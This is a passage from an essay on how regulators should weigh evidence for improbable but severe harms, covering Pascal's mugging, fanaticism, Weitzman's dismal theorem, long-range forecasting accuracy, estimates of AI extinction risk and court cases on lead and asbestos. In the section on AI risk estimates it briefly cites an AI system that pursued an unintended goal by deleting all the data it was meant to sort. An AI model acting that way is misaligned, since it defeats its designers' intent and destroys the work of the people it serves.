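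A regulator is in a worse position than Pascal, because many people can bring scenarios to an agency that has only one budget. Suppose an agency can afford ten measures costing 10 each and ranks them by the harm they prevent on average. At a probability of 5%, the restriction in Case B prevents 50. A petitioner then describes a disaster with a loss of 10^15, to which the agency assigns a probability of 1 in a trillion. Preventing it counts as 1,000, which puts it at the top of the list. Ten such petitioners would use up the budget, and later ones could outrank them by claiming larger losses. The restriction in Case B would go unfunded even if a laboratory test doubled the probability of harm to 10%.

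In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future, so this kind of demand need not depend on a belief in magic.

One reply is that the speculative risks of acting and of not acting cancel out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the expected losses balance. This reasoning works for purely invented risks, but it requires the two probabilities to be almost exactly equal. If the potential loss is 10^20, a measure costing 10 is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 10^19.

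### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He calls this "Nicolausian discounting", after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter. People often defend maximising expected value by arguing that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough to expect extreme gambles to pay off.

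Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people's decisions together determine how well the world goes. Agencies also make far more decisions than a single person does, but even a trillion independent gambles at Pascal's odds would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one success, so averaging gives a regulator little reassurance here.

A cut-off takes no account of how bad a harm would be. It also makes people disregard differences between probabilities below it, as Barrington points out in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). With a cut-off of 1 in a million, a regulator would spend nothing to reduce a risk from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion.

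Stefánsson's objection that small risks add up applies here too. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a rough estimate of 8 in a million for the risk of injury from crossing a road without looking. Someone who ignored every risk below 10 in a million would never look, and if they crossed one road a day for 80 years, they would have about a one in five chance of being injured.

Dividing up the outcomes causes a similar problem. A leak might be certain to poison one of 10 million households, each equally likely. The probability for any given household is 1 in 10 million, which is below a cut-off of 1 in a million, but no sensible regulator would ignore the leak. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that supporters of a cut-off need a procedure for recognising such cases, and that one of the two kinds available brings back fanatical verdicts.

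Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. This version ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The poisoned household then counts, because one poisoning is the normal result of the leak. The regulator still has to choose where the ends begin, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* finds comparatively little discussion of how to make that choice on principle.

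### Limiting how bad an outcome can count as being

A regulator could instead cap H. If no harm could count as more than a million, a measure costing 10 would never be worthwhile at a probability below 1 in 100,000, however large the claimed harm.

However, the limit applies to real disasters as well as invented ones. If the regulator set it at a billion deaths, the second billion would count for nothing. A smoother limit would give each further death less weight, but the second billion might still count for very little. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, since another year of suffering does not seem less bad because many others came before it.

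They also object that a limit makes the value of an action depend on events it can't affect. If the world's total value had an upper limit and events in remote galaxies had long ago brought it close to that limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement. Similarly, a regulator with a limit on total harm would have less reason to prevent an epidemic if enough terrible things had already happened elsewhere.

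Regulators might prefer a factual limit, because no product can kill more people than exist. This limit would exclude the mugger's quadrillions only if regulators left future generations out of H, and the loss of those generations may be the worst part of human extinction.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts a conclusion that others try to avoid, that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets certain to save one life, or on speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

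He also gives evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. These results are a warning for regulators, since 1% is the action threshold in Case B. They are weaker evidence that our intuitions about 1 in 10^100 are wrong, because people who misjudge a 1% risk might still be right about a far smaller one.

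If the agency accepted fanaticism, whoever described the largest disaster could claim its budget. Infinite harms would make the problem worse. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatical theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. An agency that applied such a theory to harms would neglect every finite danger as long as some measure slightly reduced the chance of an infinite one.

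### Why every response has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties are unavoidable. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years by ten but makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

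They note that the same paradox arises for harms. Here is a version for a regulator, starting with the cost of the restriction in Case B:

| Step | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,001 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each prospect seems worse than the one before, because the loss is ten times as great and almost as likely. If so, and the comparisons are consistent, the last prospect is worse than the first. The regulator should then accept a sure loss of 10 to avoid a disaster that will almost certainly never happen, a conclusion called fanaticism.

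The regulator can avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the steps. If it limits H to a million, it must reject step 6 and hold that a 99.4% chance of losing ten million is no worse than a 99.5% chance of losing one million. If it uses a cut-off of 1 in a million, the break comes after about 13,800 steps. It would then make great efforts to prevent one disaster but do nothing about another that is ten times as bad and only 0.1% less likely. The only other way to avoid the conclusion is to accept that each prospect is worse than the one before but deny that the last is worse than the first. The regulator would then have no consistent ranking of dangers to use in dividing its budget.

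In practice, a very low cut-off is probably the least harmful of these choices, provided the agency applies it to the combined risk from a whole class of products. It is arbitrary for risks close to the cut-off, but few real decisions will involve such risks.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The mugger invents his stakes, but Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that a similar problem can arise from ordinary scientific uncertainty. Whether it does depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. If a loss ten times as large is always 20 times less likely, each tenfold increase adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a "fat tail" when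 the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman argued that limited data tend to produce fat tails. Scientists estimate how variable a system is from observations that include few or no extreme events. When they allow for possible errors in that estimate, they assign extreme outcomes a higher probability.

His example was how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Averaging 22 published studies, he put the chance of more than 7°C of warming at about 5% and of more than 10°C at about 1%. After adding the greenhouse gases that thawing soils might release, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

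Weitzman's dismal theorem combines a fat tail with the standard welfare assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach complete ruin. The expected value of passing one more unit to the future is then infinite, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to assume a value for avoiding the end of civilisation, much as agencies assign a value to preventing a death. The result depends heavily on that value, which he thought could matter more than the discount rate.

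William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates this with a simpler model. Let α measure how steeply welfare falls as consumption approaches zero, and let k measure how quickly the probability of such low consumption falls. The expected loss is finite if:

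α < k + 2

It is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite when α = 3.5 and k = 1. So a fat tail alone is not enough to make it infinite, because the result also depends on how bad ruin is.

Nordhaus thought it unrealistic to treat ruin as infinitely bad, because the world should then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect what we do. In terms of the action threshold, an enormous H does not justify a measure whose e is close to zero.

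Nordhaus compared the problem to deciding how far from a fault line people may build. A regulator might begin with earthquakes that have a 1% chance each year, then include progressively rarer ones. If the safe distance levels off, the regulator can still choose a policy, though the rare earthquakes may matter a great deal. If it keeps growing without limit, no distance is enough. For climate change, he found that evidence from past climates put a fairly high upper limit on warming, and that the distribution of historical collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. He still agreed that analysts must take great care to include extreme outcomes.

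Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus's reply does not refute those ideas. Even if the expected loss is finite, a regulator who uses only the most likely size of a harm will set H too low whenever much larger harms have an appreciable probability.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Regulators may hope to escape these problems by showing that a disaster is extremely improbable. Ord and colleagues explain why such a demonstration is worth less than it appears to be. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is:

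P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a harm at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw contributes 1 in 10 million to the overall risk, and the case where the report is sound adds only about 1 in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. If a measure costs 10 and would prevent a harm valued at a billion, it is worth taking when the risk is above 1 in 100 million, so the correction changes the decision from not acting to acting.

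A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. They distinguish errors in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. American physicists made a model error in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

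Particle colliders provide a test of the argument. Before an American collider opened, physicists estimated that the chance of it producing a particle that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The estimate took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The estimate did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year.

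*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A judge could safely ignore a risk that small, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is far greater.

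The hardest figure to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the Geneva collider. A mistake in a proof of safety returns the regulator to whatever estimate would have been reasonable without the proof, but it is not evidence of danger. For the pencil, that estimate is practically zero in either direction. For a new kind of experiment it may be higher, and the regulator can reduce the overall risk by asking for independent arguments. The Geneva analysis had three. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was based on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions naturally. Black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they could not. The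 third was that the survival of very dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous kinds of black hole.

### Probabilities of a few per cent

Pascal's mugging gives regulators good reason to reject an argument that rests only on the size of a disaster. But it is a weak objection when the probability is a few per cent. At 3%, the expected loss in Case B is 30 and the restriction costs 10. Ignoring probabilities below 1 in a million, or capping H at a million, would not change that comparison.

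Supporters of early action on artificial intelligence use this distinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take a warning seriously on weaker grounds when the possible disaster is larger. It answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer if the claims are well founded. But a petitioner who learns that an agency ignores risks of 1 in a trillion can claim a risk of 5% instead.

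Ord and colleagues' formula applies to such claims too, but here it usually lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument puts the probability of harm in Case B at 5%, and the probability would be only 0.1% if the argument were wrong. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, the overall probability is about 2.6%, and the restriction is still worthwhile. If that chance is only 10%, the overall probability falls to about 0.6%, and the restriction is no longer worthwhile.

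## How reliable forecasts of distant harms are

A 5% probability of harm justifies the restriction in Case B, but only if that estimate is roughly right. Opponents of a low evidential standard doubt that anyone can know whether it is. They argue that evidence about distant harms is weaker than evidence about near ones, so a regulator who accepts plausible scenarios will mostly be acting on noise.

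A regulator can do more good than harm even if most of the scenarios it acts on are false. Suppose it considers 1,000 scenarios like Case B, of which five are real. If its plausibility test passes 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones, it will impose about 303 restrictions, nearly all of them in response to false alarms. Together they cost 3,030 and prevent 4,500 of harm on average. If the test passes 60% of the false ones, the cost rises to about 6,000, and the regulator does more harm than good. The objection therefore depends on how noisy the evidence is.

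### Adjusting an estimate for its error

A rough estimate should change a regulator's mind less than a precise one. Bayesian statistics shows by how much. It starts from a prior, which is the range of values that seemed likely before the estimate arrived. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation, or typical spread). For a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an estimate x whose error has standard deviation s becomes:

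adjusted value = x / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 then shrinks as follows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to donors who ranked charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar would do. He compared this to preferring a restaurant with three five-star reviews to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. His answer to Pascal's mugging was that if the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself, a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the mugger's offer should count for less as he raises it.

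Toby Ord, replying below the post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve is the right prior in such cases. A bell curve treats extreme values as practically impossible, while real harms may include a few disasters. Suppose the prior is that one substance in 200 causes a harm of 1,000 and the others cause none. The average harm is 5, with a standard deviation of about 70. An assessor estimates that a particular substance will cause a harm of 1,000. The table compares the adjusted harm under this prior and under a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation.

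| Standard deviation of the error | Bell-curve prior | Prior with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 57 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Restricting the substance costs 10, so under either prior the regulator should act on the better estimate but not on the rougher one. But the better estimate counts for ten times as much if the prior allows for rare disasters. The rougher estimate leaves the expected harm close to the original average of 5, not zero. If three such substances in 200 were harmful, the restriction would be worthwhile even without an estimate.

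People can also disagree about the prior. David Barry, another reader of the GiveWell post, started from a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the most cost-effective 5% of charities of its kind. He calculated that a typical charity of that kind would then spend about $260 per life saved if the cost-effectiveness of most of them varied by no more than a factor of 10, and about $4,500 if it varied by a factor of 10,000. Regulators have even less evidence about how often new technologies cause disasters.

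Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. The average of nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 3, has an error of 1, so the adjusted value is 5, compared with 1 for a single estimate. Nine estimates from experts who all read the same report would raise the value much less, because they aren't independent.

### The record of long-range forecasts

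Few researchers have measured how large forecasting errors are over several decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and checked in 2022. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries was to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some forecasters specialised in these subjects, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

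Tetlock and his colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the average scores.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
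| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Forecasts of both nuclear proliferation and border changes became less accurate further into the future, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. The nuclear specialists' forecasts were still useful 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons in that time and 9% to the cases where it didn't. The specialists on borders did no better than the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that building a bomb depends on well-defined engineering principles, while nobody understands the causes of secession nearly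 as well. If that is right, a regulator should ask how well scientists understand the mechanism of a harm before asking how many years away it is.

On average, forecasters overestimated the likelihood of nuclear proliferation by about 2 percentage points and underestimated the likelihood of border changes by about the same amount. When specialists put the likelihood of proliferation above 50%, 23% of their forecasts were false alarms, compared with 45% for generalists.

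These results come from a small study in which Tetlock gave forecasters a good chance by choosing events that change slowly. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. That scale cannot distinguish 0.5% from 2%, as the regulator in Case B needs to do.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack occurred, but the generalists would have scored better if one had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

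Older forecasts are of little help in filling the gap. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to help a foundation judge how far to trust its own. Some were easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 (the actual figure was about 370). Others were too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

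Even the precise forecasts seldom came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had been overconfident. There was usually no simple baseline to compare them with either, such as an extension of the existing trend, so a forecaster could have built an impressive record by predicting only the obvious. Many of the forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their work. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little from the record about whether long-range forecasting is feasible. Regulators therefore have no evidence that such forecasts are reliable or that they are worthless.

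### How predictability fades

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run. Philosophers have asked whether our ability to predict those effects must fade so quickly that the distant future hardly affects what we should do now. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models this problem by assuming that it gets harder to make a predictable difference the further ahead we look. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the work, he considers strategies in which someone tries to put the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives a danger, and hopes that the difference will last.

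The calculation turns on how long it lasts. If some outside event has a chance r each year of cancelling the difference, the chance that it survives for t years is:

(1 − r)^t

If something has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 61% chance of surviving for 50 years but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chances are 95% and 37%. A small disagreement about the annual risk therefore matters far more over millennia than over decades.

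Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. He argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that, for most actions, the probability of large long-run effects falls faster than their size grows, so near-term effects usually decide which action is best.

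Regulators mostly deal with shorter periods. Suppose that in Case B there is a 1% chance each year that something will make the harm irrelevant, such as a cheap way to clean up the substance. Over 50 years, this lowers the expected harm, if the mechanism is real, from 1,000 to about 605, and raises the action threshold from 1% to about 1.7%. Like discounting, this is a reason to require somewhat more evidence for a distant harm, but not to ignore it.

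### Estimates of extinction from AI

Forecasts of human extinction from artificial intelligence raise all these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail here.

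One way to forecast a harm is to rely on similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

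A forecaster could instead rely on theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No theory of comparable quality exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and how people govern it.

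The remaining method is personal judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, spent months estimating such risks. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

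At the 1% threshold in Case B, the median expert would favour action but the median superforecaster would not. For a harm a hundred times as large, both would favour action. An estimate only has to be accurate enough to show whether the probability is above or below the threshold. But forecasters have the least practice with the very small probabilities that matter for the largest harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators can't settle the disagreement by trusting the forecasters with the best records, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the 1% floor changes only one forecast in 100, and even then it barely affects the score. They calculate that it would take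 about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers depend partly on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 100,000 forecasts. Only about 1,000 of these concern events less likely than 1%, and a tournament could limit its questions to those. Large exaggerations would show up after fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 1% probability to each of 500 unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million, the forecasts would imply that about five would happen, but almost certainly none would.

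Skill at forecasting rare events can be measured in principle, though this takes many questions. The reference-class problem remains, because someone who is good at estimating the risk of rare accidents may be no good at estimating the risk of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to guess too high. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must bear the burden of proof.

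### What unreliable estimates can support

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) replies that regulators have long acted without precise probabilities, for example on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these. The examples show that regulators can act without an exact probability, but not that they can act with no idea of it.

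Tokson also argues that human extinction caused by AI has more precedent than it seems if a forecaster divides it into steps. AI systems already surpass people at some tasks, such as chess. Some have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all instead. More capable species have often driven others to extinction. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

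Breaking a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors in the steps multiply. If each of three steps has a 30% probability, given the steps before it, the overall probability is 2.7%. If every estimate is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the true overall probability could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 73%. The precedents also differ in quality. Engineers can test how often AI systems pursue unintended goals, but the fate of island birds is weak evidence of how people would respond to a dangerous machine.

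In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung proposes using the gaps in such reasoning to set a lower and an upper limit on the probability. For the lower limit, a forecaster lists the ways a disaster could happen and adds up their probabilities, without counting any overlap twice. The list will probably be incomplete, which makes the total too low. For the upper limit, the forecaster lists the ways people could avoid the disaster and multiplies the probabilities that each one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. This list will probably be incomplete too, which makes the result too high.

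In Case B, scientists might identify two routes by which the substance could cause the harm, with a combined probability of 2%. They might also identify four things that could prevent it, each with a 50% chance of failing even if the others have failed, so the probability that all four fail is about 6%. Both figures exceed the 1% threshold, so the regulator should act even if the scientists have overlooked something. But the method corrects only for omissions, so if the scientists have overestimated the probability of the two routes, the true probability of harm could be below 2%.

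People who object to numbers still have to judge the risk, and a stated probability makes that judgment easier to check. "Negligible" might mean 1% to one official and one in a million to another. If a scientist puts the probability in Case B at 5% and adds that it would rise to 20% if the substance reached deep groundwater, colleagues know what evidence would change the estimate. They can also ask the scientist to forecast next year's groundwater readings, then check the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such short-range forecasts, including forecasts of how well AI systems will perform. A good record on these questions is some evidence that a scientist understands the mechanism, but it doesn't test the final step from contamination to catastrophe.

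A figure of 3% that nobody can defend might be far too low as well as far too high. If it is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true value is either 0.3% or 30%, and the average is about 15%. Even if it is nine times as likely to be too high, the average is still about 3.3%. Someone whose prior is one in a million would give 30% far less than a one in ten chance, and Karnofsky's adjustment would then pull the estimate down sharply. But such a low prior needs a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

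### Forecasts of AI progress

Researchers have at least begun to check forecasts of AI progress against events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In another survey that year, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey counted AI as generally intelligent only if it outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

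The underestimate is evidence against the idea that AI experts exaggerate everything about their field. It doesn't show that their estimates of harm are too low, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still overestimate how dangerous it will be. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a very capable system by some date at 50%, and the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe at 2%, which makes the overall risk 1%. Raising the first figure to 90% would raise the overall risk only to 1.8%, while changing the second to 0.2% or 20% would change it to 0.1% or 10%. Most of the disagreement about extinction is about the second figure, and benchmark results provide little evidence about it.

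Faster progress affects timing more directly. If dangerous systems may arrive sooner than experts expected, the deadline for action may also come sooner, which leaves less time for decisive evidence and lowers q.

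## How courts and regulators have set the bar, and how it turned out

Companies have often sued when regulators acted on disputed forecasts of harm, and judges then had to decide how much evidence the law required. Most of the leading cases concern hazards whose effects may take years or decades to appear, so they are a fair test of whether the law sets a different standard of evidence for long-term harms.

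### An unproved theory about a lake

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began processing iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota. It flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day, and Duluth and other towns drank the water. In 1973 the federal government and its allies in a pollution case argued that the waste, and the dust from the plant, contained fibres much like asbestos. After a 139-day trial, a federal judge ordered the discharges to stop at once, which meant closing the plant. He admitted in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* that nobody could quantify the danger, and noted that asbestos diseases do not increase significantly until 15 to 20 years after exposure begins. The plant had been open for only 19 years, so the absence of extra cancers was weak evidence that it was safe.

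On appeal in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bright (1975) examined each step of the theory. Experts could not tell some of the fibres apart from amosite, a form of asbestos that causes cancer. But most of the fibres were short, and scientists disagreed about whether short ones do any harm. Nobody could count the fibres reliably either. There was further doubt about the drinking water, because every study linking asbestos to human disease concerned people who had inhaled it. But asbestos workers died of gastrointestinal cancer at two to three times the expected rate, perhaps because they coughed up fibres and swallowed them, though nobody had proved that explanation.

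The trial court had commissioned one direct test, in which researchers examined tissue from recently deceased people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years and found virtually no fibres from the plant. Before the results were known, the plaintiffs' main medical witness had said that such a finding would persuade him there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The appeal court took the study as good evidence that there was no emergency, but not as proof that the water was safe.

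Bright concluded that the probability of harm was no more than 50 percent. The court still ordered Reserve to end the pollution, because "an acceptable but unproved medical theory" gave doctors reasonable grounds for concern. It relied heavily on Arnold Brown, the principal expert appointed by the trial court. Brown could not predict as a scientist that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought that a known cause of human cancer should not be in the drinking water. He applied two standards to the same evidence, much as Hansson's model allows regulators to use data that scientists would not yet put in a textbook.

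Because the evidence was weak, the court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, for which the company had proposed spending about $243 million. A chronology in *Environmental Justice* gives 15 April 1980 as the deadline for leaving the lake. The court demanded faster action on the dust because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger. Reserve had more than 3,000 employees and, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, produced 12% of the country's iron ore. Allowing more time made C much smaller than an immediate closure would have, so a lower probability of harm was enough to justify the order.

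### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and scientists had questioned its safety from the start. In November 1973, after a court gave it 30 days to decide, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this wording required proof of actual harm.

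Challengers to the EPA's rule lowering the lead content of gasoline won at first. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011) reports that two of three judges found that the EPA had applied the wrong standard, and that its evidence would have been too weak even under the standard it preferred. All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them, and that a town endangered by a hurricane may escape without any damage.

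The manufacturers also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to set a fixed probability and drew on *Reserve Mining* for the principle that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Doubling the harm likewise halves the action threshold.

The formula in *Ethyl* leaves out C and e, but the law addressed some drawbacks of regulation separately. The EPA had to consider other feasible ways of reducing emissions. Before banning an additive outright, it also had to find that the likely substitutes would not be as dangerous.

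The D.C. Circuit gave four reasons why the EPA could not wait for certainty:

- The harm might appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and people had breathed lead at current levels for at most 15 to 20 years.
- Everyone was exposed, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison.
- People also absorbed lead from food and old paint, which made the effect of petrol hard to isolate.
- Scientists could not ethically speed up the research by giving people dangerous doses.

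Only the first concerns delay. The others could apply to a harm that appears within a week.

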